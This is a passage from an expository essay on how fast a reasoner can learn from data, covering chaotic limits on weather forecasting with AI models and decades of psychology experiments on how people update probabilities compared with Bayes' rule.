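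Other replies concerned how high the limits are. One commenter wrote that there is a theoretical limit to how fast a given processor can multiply, but that he wouldn't back all of human civilisation in a multiplication contest against a ZX81, a cheap home computer from 1981. He thought human brains might be specialised for what was useful to animals, and would be a bit surprised if that included scientific inference. Others argued that approximate answers are often good enough. For example, programs can find tours of millions of cities that are probably within 2 or 3 percent of the shortest. The author answered that no single shortcut works for every problem, so a mind needs knowledge to choose the right one. The results on approximate inference support this answer because they rule out a quick method that works on every network.

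The most important reply for real AI systems is that they don't start from nothing, as titotal also accepted. A commenter noted that the internet already holds more recordings than anyone could play in ten thousand years, and hundreds of terabytes of writing. A system trained on these has a large share of the abstractions people have built up over centuries, and can hold more of them at once than any one person. The essay's argument then no longer counts against such a system and may even count in its favour, because a mind that already has more results can reach the next one sooner, provided that doesn't require new observations.

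### Errors that double every day

Even with enough data to find the right laws and enough computation to apply them, a reasoner may be unable to predict what will happen. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting conditions grow until they dominate the outcome. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) gives the example of weather. Forecasters have few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, and because any initial imprecision grows, extending a forecast can take exponentially more measurements. An early draft of the paper quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence on what this means for AI: "Further computational power doesn't help you in this instance, because uncertainty dominates."

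For example, suppose a forecaster measures today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees, the error doubles each day, and a forecast is useless once it is wrong by 10 degrees. The forecast then lasts

log₂(largest useful error / initial error)

days, which here is log₂(100), or 6.6.

| Initial error in degrees | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 days |
| 0.0001 | 16.6 days |
| 0.0000001 | 26.6 days |

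An error that doubles daily grows 1,024-fold in ten days, so a thousandfold better measurement extends the forecast by only about ten days. This limit would remain even if the forecaster knew the equations of the atmosphere perfectly.

In the actual atmosphere, forecast errors don't have a single doubling time. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report, which found that errors in an early climate model doubled every five days. At that rate, making the initial errors a thousand times smaller would add 50 days. But in physics-based models that include small-scale motions, tiny errors grow much faster than large ones. If halving the error added one day, halving it again added half a day, and each further halving added half as much as the one before, no improvement in instruments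 could add more than two days. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate that a tenfold reduction in today's initial errors would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days.

AI models trained on about 40 years of weather records now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of records. That estimate assumed a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and copy what happened next. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for how the weather changes, and can apply what they learn in one region to similar events in another.

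Hassanzadeh and colleagues also credit the coarseness of the training data, which leave out fast, small motions. The models learn the average effect of these motions without the rapid error growth they cause. Forecasts from a version of the AI model Pangu-Weather that advances a day at a time stay useful for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for a version that advances an hour at a time. So a better method removed the need for an impossible amount of data, but forecasts still stop being useful after about nine days.

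Vonich and Hakim also produced forecasts that appear to pass this limit, but they needed the later weather to do it, so no forecaster could have done the same at the time. They took 732 starting times in 2020 and adjusted the starting conditions until GraphCast, another AI weather model, reproduced the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent on average, and in a subset of cases some skill remained for 33 days. When they gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at only 21 percent, on day four, so some of the adjustments must have been compensating for GraphCast's own errors.

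Their follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), supports this reading. Adjusting GraphCast without changing the starting conditions improved its forecasts by a similar amount. A close fit in hindsight therefore can't show how far ahead people could forecast with perfect measurements.

Chaos limits the prediction of particular events more than the discovery of laws. It affects the speed of science mainly when researchers hope to replace an experiment with a simulation, since a simulation of a chaotic process may go wrong even if its equations are all correct.

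Sotala himself argues that the existence of limits on prediction doesn't show that humans are anywhere near them, and Yudkowsky made the same point about limits on what data can reveal. In the early draft, Sotala points to a forecasting tournament on world events, in which the best amateurs predicted 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted 100 days ahead. If errors about world events doubled every month, predicting those extra 200 days ahead would have required starting information about a hundred times as precise. The best forecasters probably had nothing like that advantage, so chaos was most likely not what held the others back.

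## Laboratory experiments: how people revise probabilities

Much of what psychologists know about how far people fall short of Bayes' rule comes from problems about bags of poker chips. Edwards explained the task with an imaginary example. In one bag, 70 percent of the chips are red and 30 percent are blue. In another, the percentages are reversed. Someone tosses a coin to choose a bag, then draws 12 chips from it, replacing each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The task is to estimate the probability that they came from the mostly red bag.

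A red chip is 7/3 times as probable if the bag is mostly red, and a blue chip is 7/3 times as probable if it is mostly blue. The four blue chips therefore cancel four of the red ones, which leaves

likelihood ratio = (7/3)^8 × (3/7)^4 = (7/3)^4 ≈ 30

The coin toss made the prior odds even, so the posterior odds are about 30 to 1, a probability of 97 percent. Edwards reported that most people's intuitive answer is roughly 70 or 80 percent. An answer of 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3, would be correct after drawing a single red chip, but the evidence here is equivalent to four red chips.

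*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments on problems like this. Participants usually revised their probabilities too little, whatever prior they were given, but the shortfall was smaller when each chip carried less information. They came closest to Bayes' rule when they gave odds on a logarithmic scale, so the size of the shortfall depends partly on how people have to express their answers.

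In 1972 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried a similar problem with cards. Two thirds of the cards in one deck had one mark and a third had another, and the second deck had the opposite mixture. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, a long review of such experiments, gives the median answers from three groups, each of which saw a different number of cards:

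| Cards of each kind | Evidence | Correct answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 2 bits | 80% | 68% |
| 8 and 4 | 4 bits | 94% | 70% |
| 40 and 20 | 20 bits | 99.9999% | 70% |

People's answers hardly changed even though the evidence grew tenfold. They seem to have relied on the ratio of the cards, which was two to one each time, when they should have used the difference between the two counts. This result is extreme, and in most later experiments people took some account of the number of cards.

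### Engineers, lawyers and taxis

Kahneman and Tversky also pointed out an error that often makes people revise probabilities too much. In a 1973 experiment they described a man called Jack, who was careful and ambitious, took no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. They told one group that they had picked the description at random from those of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and another group that they had picked it from those of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers.

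The description is equally strong evidence for both groups, so the first group's odds that Jack was an engineer should have been (70/30) / (30/70), or about 5.4, times the second group's. The estimates, averaged over Jack and four similar descriptions, were 55 percent in the first group and 50 percent in the second, so the first group's odds were only 1.2 times as high. Participants used the base rates correctly when they had no description, which shows that they understood them. Later experimenters have repeated the result with Jack many times, though their participants usually gave the base rates some weight.

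In another well-known example, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85 percent of the cabs are blue and 15 percent are green. A witness says the cab was green, and tests show that this witness identifies either colour correctly 80 percent of the time. The prior odds for green are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the posterior odds are 60 to 85, a probability of 41 percent. In a 1980 study by Maya Bar-Hillel, about a tenth of respondents came close to this, and 36 percent gave the witness's accuracy, 80 percent, as their answer.

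Far fewer people neglected the base rate when Tversky and Kahneman reworded the problem for a different group, saying that blue cabs were involved in 85 percent of the city's cab accidents. The arithmetic was the same, but the new wording suggests that blue cabs cause more accidents. Bar-Hillel thought people ignore a base rate when it seems less relevant to the particular case than the other information they have.

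### One equation for both errors

The two findings look contradictory. People who underinfer hold on too tightly to what they thought before, while people who neglect base rates let go of it too easily. The economist David Grether introduced an equation in 1980 that allows for both:

log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

Bayes' rule is the case where c and d both equal 1. If c is below 1, the person underinfers, meaning they give the evidence too little weight, and if d is below 1, they neglect base rates. With two equally likely bags, the log prior odds are zero, so d has no effect and c can be calculated from the person's answer. Someone who says 70 percent after eight red chips and four blue has a c of 0.25. In the cab problem, an answer of 80 percent fits a c of 1 and a d of 0.

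A single answer cannot determine both c and d, and the two errors can offset each other. Suppose someone has a c of 0.5 and a d of 0.6. If the witness says "green", this person puts the probability of green at 41 percent, which is correct. If the witness says "blue", the person puts the probability of blue at 85 percent, the same as before the testimony, but the correct probability is 96 percent. The errors cancel when the evidence points against the prior and add up when it points the same way.

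If 99 percent of the cabs were blue, hearing the witness say "blue" would even lower this person's confidence in blue, from 99 to 97 percent. Troutman and Shanteau found a similar drop in a 1977 experiment that Benjamin describes. They showed people beads that favoured one of two boxes, and people put that box's probability at 69.9 percent on average. The experimenters then drew a "sample" of no beads and asked for an update, and the average fell to 66.9 percent.

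### What decades of experiments have in common

Benjamin pooled data from 16 papers in which participants saw all the evidence at once, and estimated c at 0.20 and d at 0.60. For evidence that arrived one piece at a time, the averages from eight papers were 0.53 for c and 0.88 for d. The estimates behind these two averages varied widely, from 0.25 to 1.23 for c and from 0.51 to 1.88 for d.

A c of 0.20 means people need five bits of evidence to move as far as one bit should move them, and a c of 0.53 means they need about two. These figures are close to Edwards's rule of thumb of two to five observations. In experiments that paid people for accuracy, c was higher, at 0.38, but d was lower, at 0.43. Payment may therefore help people use evidence but not base rates, although the paid experiments also differed from the others in other ways.

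The shortfall grows with the amount of evidence. When people saw only one chip or card, c averaged 0.70, and all nine papers Benjamin found that compared different sample sizes reported lower values of c in larger samples. People also pay too much attention to proportions. In one experiment, participants compared two sets of coin tosses as evidence that a coin was biased towards heads, and more than two thirds thought that 8 heads and 2 tails were stronger evidence than 70 heads and 30 tails. If the coin must favour either heads or tails by a fixed amount, the strength of the evidence depends only on the excess of heads, which is 6 in the first set and 40 in the second.

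Some of this might come from a reluctance to give answers close to 0 or 100 percent, but an experiment by Dale Griffin and Tversky shows that this can't be the whole explanation. It included samples of 3 heads out of 3, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9 and 10 out of 17. Heads outnumber tails by 3 in every sample, so the correct answer is always about 77 percent. People still gave less extreme answers for the larger samples.

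The averages also hide large differences between people. In several experiments that presented evidence in sequence, between a third and a half of participants did not change their answer at all when they received a new piece. One researcher concluded that these cases accounted for the underinference. Others excluded them and still found that people revised their answers too little.

Small errors in c and d can add up over a long series of results. The table compares the correct probability with the one a person would reach by applying Benjamin's averages for sequences (c = 0.53, d = 0.88) after every result. It uses the earlier example of a theory that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and gains one bit of evidence from each result.

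| Results so far | Correct probability | With c = 0.53 and d = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 51% | 57% |
| 15 | 97% | 83% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 95% |

At first this person is too confident, because each update discounts the long odds against the theory. Later they are too cautious, because each update also discounts earlier results that supported it. Their odds in favour of the theory never rise above about 21 to 1. The table shows what the averages imply and isn't a forecast of how a real research field would behave, because laboratory sequences are much shorter than this and scientists can write their earlier results down.

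Taken at face value, these experiments suggest that a perfect reasoner would need perhaps a fifth to a half as much data as an unaided person to become equally confident in such problems. The difference could be greater in large samples, since people in the 60-card problem extracted little more than one of the 20 bits of evidence available. But a person with a pocket calculator could manage with as little data as the perfect reasoner.

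### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Benjamin called underinference "by far the dominant direction of bias". That may partly reflect how strong the evidence was that researchers chose to test. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, point out that in every earlier experiment that showed people a single chip or card of this kind, it pointed to the right answer at least 60 percent of the time. Researchers had not systematically tested weaker evidence.

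The researchers recruited 500 people online. A computer chose a green or a purple deck at random and showed each participant the suit of one card from it. If 55 percent of the green deck are spades and 55 percent of the purple deck are diamonds, a spade makes the green deck 55 percent likely. This percentage is the accuracy of the signal, which here is the card's suit. The experiment used 16 levels of accuracy, from just above 50 percent to about 95 percent. The decks contained 337 or 1,665 cards, so people saw awkward fractions such as 202/337 and had no round percentage to copy.

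Nearly everyone revised their probabilities in the right direction, and on average they revised them more when the evidence was stronger. But they did not distinguish enough between weak and strong evidence. They treated very weak signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong ones as about two thirds as strong. They switched from overinference to underinference at a signal accuracy of about 64 percent.

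The explanation that Augenblick and colleagues propose is cognitive imprecision. A person knows which way a piece of evidence points but has only a rough sense of its strength. Knowing that this sense is unreliable, they adjust their estimate towards a typical strength, which raises it for weak evidence and lowers it for strong evidence. One version of the model gives the formula

perceived strength = k × S^β

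where S is the size of the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The exponent β is the share of the variation in people's estimates that comes from real differences in strength and not from error. If β were 1, people would distinguish strengths perfectly, and if it were 0, they would react to all evidence alike. The best fit to the card experiment was a k of 0.88 and a β of 0.76, which implies the following average answers:

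| Accuracy of the card | Correct answer | Answer from the formula | Perceived strength / true strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 50.5% | 51.1% | 2.2 |
| 55% | 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 80% | 75.5% | 0.8 |
| 95% | 95% | 88% | 0.7 |

No single value of c describes people, because under the formula c falls from more than 2 to about 0.7 as the evidence gets stronger. One bit of evidence corresponds to an accuracy of 67 percent, just past the point where people switch from overreacting to underreacting, so they judge it almost correctly.

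Overinference from one weak card is tiny in percentage points. It could matter more for someone who reads many weak pieces of news that all point the same way. But Augenblick and colleagues also found that people react less to several cards than to a single card of the same total strength, so the two errors would partly offset each other.

They repeated the experiment in 2024 with another 500 people and unequal priors. The pattern held, with a switch at 68 percent. Base-rate neglect was slight, with a d between 0.94 and 0.98 depending on the method, far above Benjamin's 0.60. The design may explain some of the difference. The experimenters lowered the prior by adding decks, which makes the prior easier to see than a percentage in a story about cabs. Base-rate neglect also appeared only when the evidence was strong, so including many weak signals raised the average d.

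In a third experiment, 500 basketball fans had to judge the strength of the evidence for themselves. They were told how likely a team was to win in a given situation and gave a new probability each time a team scored or missed. Their answers were compared with those of a calculator based on past games. A basket is weak evidence in the first quarter and strong evidence late in the fourth. Fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the weight they deserved and fourth-quarter events less than two thirds of it. Their β was 0.41, which means they distinguished strong from weak evidence less well than people did with the cards, even though they knew the game. This makes it less likely that the pattern is just a result of unfamiliar arithmetic.

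### A test that works on markets

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the correct probability at each moment. Augenblick and colleagues got round this with a test that needs only the beliefs themselves. It compares two quantities:

movement = sum of the squared changes in a probability

uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) at the start, minus p(1 − p) at the end

For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the two are equal on average, because such a person changes their mind only when they learn something.

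Suppose someone starts at 50 percent, receives a signal that is right 80 percent of the time, and then learns the truth. Their uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0. Someone who correctly moves to 80 percent after the signal also has an average total movement of 0.25: 0.09 for the first step and 0.16 for the second. Someone who overreacts and moves to 90 percent averages 0.33, because they have further to move back when the signal is wrong. Someone who moves only to 60 percent averages 0.21.

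The researchers applied the test to more than 5 million transactions on an online betting exchange, covering about 260,000 matches in five sports. They also used about two decades of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. An option pays out according to the level of the index on a fixed date, so a set of option prices implies probabilities for that level. In both markets, news is only slightly informative when the outcome is far off and becomes much more informative as the outcome approaches.

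The prices moved too much early on and too little near the end. In basketball the switch came around the end of the third quarter, as it did among the fans in the experiment, and in the options market it came about ten trading days before expiry. So the pattern holds even where mistakes cost money, although the departures from Bayes' rule in the sports markets are fairly modest. Under Bayes' rule, each extra unit of uncertainty reduction would bring one extra unit of movement. It brought between 0.81 and 0.95 units in the five sports and about 0.7 in options.

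Option prices don't directly measure anyone's beliefs, because they also reflect how much investors dislike risk. Dozens of different adjustments for this made little difference, though. Base-rate neglect can also produce too much movement, so the conclusion that traders misjudge the strength of news depends on the market data matching the experiments.

### Overreaction in other tasks

Other recent experiments suggest that the direction of the error depends on the task. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) gave participants the same information for two tasks. Participants underreacted when inferring a hidden state, such as which bag the chips came from, and overreacted when forecasting an outcome.

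The number of possibilities may matter too. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, propose a model in which limited attention and imprecise thinking lead people to overreact when a problem is complicated and the evidence is noisy. In their earlier experiments, people updated too little when there were two possible states and too much when there were more. A scientific question usually has more than two possible answers, so the classic bag experiments could be a poor guide even to whether scientists update too little or too much.

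*Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2026) questions whether c and d isolate the errors they are supposed to measure. Participants guessed the percentage of red balls in an urn chosen from 99 with different mixtures, and reported a range of probabilities instead of one number. An analysis that allowed only for wrong weights on the evidence and the prior showed overinference and base-rate neglect on average. When the analysis also allowed for other biases, such as reading too much into a run of one colour, only base-rate neglect remained on average. Individuals still made large errors in different directions, which mostly cancelled out in the average.

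### Confidence, retractions and feedback

How sure people are of their initial estimate also affects how far they revise it, sometimes when it shouldn't. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) showed participants a grid of 100 black and white squares, then told them a computer had picked one of the squares at random. The share of white squares was the prior probability that the chosen square was white. Participants saw the grid for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds, and then got a clue about the chosen square's colour that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time.

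After the longer look, participants were more confident about the grid, gave more weight to the prior and less to the clue, and fell further short of the correct update. Bayes' rule doesn't justify this. Someone who thinks the grid is equally likely to have 40 or 60 white squares should give the chosen square a 50 percent chance of being white, so a clue about that square should move them exactly as far as it moves someone who has counted 50 white squares. Everyone did the quick version first, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the difference.

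People also find it hard to disregard evidence that has been withdrawn. In a 2024 paper by Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, cited by Augenblick and colleagues, participants underreacted to strong evidence and underreacted even more to the news that it had been withdrawn. If scientists behave the same way, a retracted finding will keep some of its influence even on those who know about the retraction.

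Feedback seems to help only to a limited extent, though the research that Benjamin reviews on this is sparse and mostly old. In a 1969 study, people who saw the correct probability after each of 200 problems underinferred less than people who learned only which answer was true, but neither group improved noticeably after the first few problems. In a 1975 study, the same kind of feedback removed underinference within about ten problems. The participants then overinferred on a new type of problem that untrained people tend to get right. They had apparently learned to give more extreme answers without learning to judge evidence better.

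Long training may help more. Students with 114 hours of teaching and practice in probability came much closer to Bayes' rule than untrained people did. Base-rate neglect seems harder to correct. Goodie and Fantino concluded in 1999 that extensive training with explicit feedback reduces but doesn't eliminate it.

### The third bag

The tasks with bags, decks and cabs all give people the possible explanations in advance. Edwards (1966) made clear that this leaves out part of making a decision. His report for the US Air Force, *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, listed 13 steps in the process. The third is identifying the possible states of the world, the tenth is judging the strength of each piece of evidence, and the eleventh is combining the pieces. In his main experiment, Edwards studied only the judging and combining, and assumed that someone had already done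 the rest.

That experiment compared four ways of assessing military threats. In the system Edwards favoured, people estimated the likelihood ratio of each report and a computer multiplied the ratios. He found this system at least twice as efficient as the next best. In his list of steps, people still identified the possible states.

Most of the tasks also give participants the probability of the evidence under each explanation, which scientists usually have to judge for themselves. The basketball experiment is closer to real life in this respect, but its only possible outcomes were a win for one team or the other.

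A missing hypothesis can matter more than all the errors in c and d. Suppose the eight red chips and four blue could also have come from a third bag, with 60 percent red chips, that was as likely at the start as each of the other two. This bag would explain the draw almost as well as the 70 percent bag does, so the correct probability for the 70 percent bag would be 51 percent instead of 97. Someone who applied Bayes' rule perfectly but considered only the first two bags would be much further from the correct answer than the typical participant, who says 70. Outside the laboratory, there is often a possibility that people haven't considered, so some of the caution that psychologists count as an error might be useful. Experiments that list every possibility in advance can't show how often it is useful, or how good people are at thinking of possibilities they haven't been given.

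## Laboratory experiments: where people come close to the ideal

In problems about bags and decks, people have to combine stated percentages in unfamiliar situations. They come much closer to Bayes' rule in some tasks that rely on their senses or on everyday experience, so their errors with poker chips aren't a fair measure of human inference in general.

### A ridge seen and felt

Someone who looks at an object while holding it has two estimates of its size, both slightly wrong. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and no size is more likely than another beforehand, the best estimate under Bayes' rule is a weighted average of the two. The weight on each sense should be inversely proportional to the variance of its errors. If touch has twice the typical error of vision, for example, vision should get 80 percent of the weight and touch 20 percent.

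In 2002, two vision scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether people do this. Four observers judged the height of a raised bar, which averaged 55 millimetres. They saw it as a pattern of dots in a three-dimensional display, and felt it with a finger and thumb through motorised devices that pushed back as a solid object would. The researchers first measured the smallest difference in height that each sense could detect reliably. It was about 4.7 millimetres for touch. For vision it was 2.2 millimetres when the picture was clear, and 11 when the researchers scattered the dots most. The ideal weight follows from these thresholds:

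weight on vision = (touch threshold)² / [(touch threshold)² + (vision threshold)²]

This gives sight a weight of 82 percent for the clear picture and 15 percent for the noisiest one. The observers then saw and felt the bar together for one second. In some trials the seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 millimetres, and the observers' answers showed how much weight they gave to each sense. The weights were close to those predicted. The noise changed at random from trial to trial, so the observers must have adjusted the weights within that second. They also detected smaller differences with both senses than with either alone, by roughly the amount the formula predicts. They received no feedback, and none of them noticed that the two heights sometimes conflicted.

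Other perceptual experiments are less clear-cut. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, write that people match the ideal qualitatively but only sometimes quantitatively. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* adds that most researchers compared a perfect Bayesian observer with a crude rule of thumb, but not with an observer who follows Bayes' rule imprecisely. Claims of perfect inference are therefore probably too strong. When experimenters blur a picture, the blur may also cause most of the errors and hide smaller ones in how people combine the evidence.

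### Films, cakes and pharaohs

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, tested whether people infer well when making conscious judgments. They asked two groups of undergraduates (208 and 142) to predict a total from a single number. A typical question was how much a film would earn in total if it had taken $10 million so far. Each student answered one question per topic, and they compared the median answers with the predictions of a Bayesian who knew the real distribution of film earnings, life spans and so on.

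The best prediction method depends on the topic. Most films earn little and a few earn enormous amounts, so the best guess for a film's total is always about 50 percent more than it has earned so far, or $60 million for a film that has earned $40 million. Life spans cluster around 75 years, so 75 is a sensible prediction for a man of 18, 39 or 51, while a man of 96 will probably live only a little longer. The students' median answers followed these patterns. They were indistinguishable from the ideal for life spans, film earnings, film lengths, poem lengths and terms in Congress, and close to it for cake baking times, whose distribution has no simple shape.

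The students did worse on the reigns of pharaohs. Here the ideal rule adds a fixed number of years:

predicted reign = years so far + b × ln 2

where b is larger if reigns are typically longer. Historical lists give a b of about 9.3, so the rule adds 6.5 years. But when Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a typical reign lasted, the median answer was 30 years, nearly twice the true figure. That implies a b of 17.9 and adds 12.4 years. For a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years, the prediction becomes 23 years instead of 17 or 18. The students' predictions closely matched this second version, which suggests that they reasoned well from a wrong prior.

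However, medians can make individuals look wiser than they are. In a reply with the same main title, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) simulated people who could remember only two examples of each thing. To predict a film's total earnings, each simulated person ignored any remembered film that had earned less than this one already had, then guessed the lowest remaining figure. If none remained, they guessed 30 percent more than the film's current earnings. The medians of these simulated groups fitted the students' medians better than the Bayesian model did on six of the eight topics. The rule did badly on very old people, predicting that a man of 96 would live to about 125.

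Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, tested the two explanations on one person at a time. Each question depended on the person's previous answer. If someone had predicted that a film would earn $80 million, the next question was about a film that had so far earned a random amount between zero and $80 million. Someone with only two films in mind will eventually give the smaller film's total and then keep repeating it, because no later question can use a higher figure. If people instead draw each answer at random from the correct posterior, the distribution of their answers will eventually match their prior. The participants' answers did not fit the two-example model, and suggested that individuals know quite a lot about how everyday quantities vary. This rules out a small, fixed set of remembered examples, but not the idea that people consult a few examples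 at a time from a much larger store.

### The same problem in two formats

People also do better on textbook problems when the numbers come in a different form. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, used this problem about breast cancer screening, among others:

| Probabilities | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|
| A woman of 40 at a routine screening has a 1% chance of having breast cancer. | Of every 1,000 women of 40 at a routine screening, 10 have breast cancer. |
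| If she has it, the chance of a positive test is 80%. | Of these 10, 8 test positive. |
| If she doesn't, the chance of a positive test is 9.6%. | Of the other 990, 95 test positive. |
| She tests positive. What is the chance that she has cancer? | How many of the women who test positive have cancer? |

In the right-hand version, 8 + 95 = 103 women test positive and 8 of them have cancer, so the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer is 8 out of 103, or 7.8 percent. The left-hand version has the same answer, but the reader has to multiply the prior odds of 1 to 99 by a likelihood ratio of about 8.3. In an earlier study, 95 out of 100 physicians put the probability between 70 and 80 percent.

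Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 such problems to 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. An answer counted as Bayesian only if it was correct to the nearest percentage point and the student's notes showed a valid method. Students met this standard 16 percent of the time with probabilities and 46 percent of the time with natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) describe later research in which physicians also improved with natural frequencies, and 46 percent of them reached the right answer.

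Natural frequencies help because they keep the actual counts. The 8 and the 95 already reflect how rare the disease is, so the reader can ignore the base rate and still get the right answer. Percentages of a group, such as "1% of women", are frequencies too, but they didn't help in a second experiment. In that experiment, 15 students gave 1,080 answers to problems that used either probabilities or these percentages. They gave 60 Bayesian answers with percentages, compared with 66 with probabilities.

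Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suggested an evolutionary reason why people do better with counts than with percentages: people and animals learned from counts of events long before anyone invented percentages. But the simpler arithmetic might explain the result without any special adaptation. Either way, many errors on these problems come from the form of the numbers, and simply switching to counts corrects a good share of them, though about half of the answers were still wrong.

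### What Kahneman, Tversky and Koehler said

Gigerenzer had gone further elsewhere, arguing that errors such as base-rate neglect disappear when people deal with frequencies. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that he had misdescribed their views and overlooked contrary evidence. They had never claimed that a problem's format made no difference, and in 1983 they had themselves reported that switching from percentages to counts reduced one common error from 65 to 25 percent of answers.

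They also gave examples of errors that persist when people judge frequencies. In one experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and imagined 1,000 women like her. One group estimated how many were bank tellers, and the middle answer was between 13 and 20. Another group estimated how many were bank tellers and active feminists, and the middle answer was more than 50. The second estimate should not have been larger than the first, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

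A 1988 experiment by Gluck and Bower is harder to explain with Gigerenzer's view. Participants diagnosed 250 imaginary patients and learned the right answer after each one. One disease was three times as common as the other. Afterwards, participants estimated how often patients with a given symptom had the rarer disease. They answered as if both diseases were equally common, neglecting the base rate even though they had seen the frequencies for themselves.

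The psychologist Jonathan Koehler criticised the research more broadly in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996). He argued that people almost always give base rates some weight, and more when they learn them from experience. Kahneman and Tversky largely agreed with the first point, writing that people generally underweight stated base rates but don't ignore them. Koehler also argued that few of the standard problems have a single correct answer, because a sensible person's prior need not match the base rate given in the story. He wanted more research on how people use the unreliable and changing base rates of real life.

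The cab problem from the previous section illustrates his second point. The usual answer of 41 percent assumes that the witness makes the same errors on the street as in the court's test, where half the cabs were green. But a witness who knows that most cabs in the city are blue might say "green" only when the cab looked very green, which makes the testimony stronger. In a 2005 chapter for the *Handbook of Cognition*, McKenzie reports a calculation by Michael Birnbaum that puts the probability at 82 percent if the witness makes as few errors as possible. That is almost exactly the answer people tend to give. The figure depends on further assumptions, but a standard version of the calculation, with bell-shaped errors in what the witness sees, still gives about 71 percent, far above 41.

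This defence works less well for experiments with bags of chips, where the experimenter states the odds and draws the chips at random. Koehler's criticism therefore makes base-rate neglect look less serious, but most of the evidence for underinference still holds.

### Noise in the reasoning itself

People do much better on the tasks involving ridges and films than on those involving chips and cabs. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* traces departures from the ideal to limits on what the brain can compute and represent, but researchers disagree about which limits matter most.

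One possible reason people fall short of the ideal is inference noise, meaning random error in combining pieces of evidence. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (2016), Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues separated it from errors in seeing the evidence and in choosing a response. Participants saw a series of striped patches whose tilt gave weak evidence about which of several categories was correct. *Noise in Cognition* explains how to tell the errors apart. Errors in combining evidence can occur after every patch and so accumulate, while an error in choosing a response occurs only once, however many patches there are.

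Drugowitsch and colleagues found that imperfect inference caused most of the suboptimal choices. About two thirds of this suboptimality came from random imprecision, and the rest from consistent biases. Showing people the same series twice helps separate the two, because a biased rule should produce the same mistake both times, while random errors differ.

Noise can also look like underinference when researchers average probabilities. Suppose the correct odds are 32 to 1, a probability of 97 percent, and half of a group overestimates the evidence by three bits while the other half underestimates it by the same amount. The first half will say 99.6 percent and the second 80 percent, for an average of 90 percent. But noise that is equally likely to err in either direction shouldn't change the median much, so it can't explain why the median answer in the 60-card problem was only 70 percent. People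 must also be pulling their answers towards a typical value, as in the model that Augenblick and colleagues proposed.

### A few possibilities at a time

According to another account, people bring a few possibilities to mind, with more likely ones coming up more often, and judge by how many favour each bag instead of calculating probabilities. If someone imagines only two possibilities and both favour the same bag, an answer of 100 percent would be rash. Some versions of the account therefore add one extra possibility in favour of each bag, which makes the answer 3 out of 4.

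Two samples and this correction give surprisingly good predictions for the card problems that Kahneman and Tversky tested in 1972:

| Cards of each kind | Correct answer | Average with two samples | Median answer in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 80% | 65% | 68% |
| 8 and 4 | 94% | 72% | 70% |
| 40 and 20 | 99.9999% | 75% | 70% |

The match is only rough, since it compares averages with medians. Still, sampling explains why people's answers vary, why crowds do better than individuals, and why far more evidence may hardly change an answer. It fits the cab problem less well. If people drew two samples from the usual posterior of 41 percent, they would say about 46 percent on average, but many say 80. They would have to be sampling from the wrong distribution, and limited sampling doesn't explain why.

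### Shortcuts from experience

A person who repeatedly meets the same kind of problem could learn a quick way to get from the evidence to the answer, and reuse it. In *A Theory of Learning to Infer* (2020), Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues proposed that the brain does this with limited capacity, so its answers are most accurate for the problems it meets most often. People would then give too little weight to whichever had usually been less informative, the priors or the evidence. In an experiment, the researchers got people to underweight either one by changing the mix of problems they practised on.

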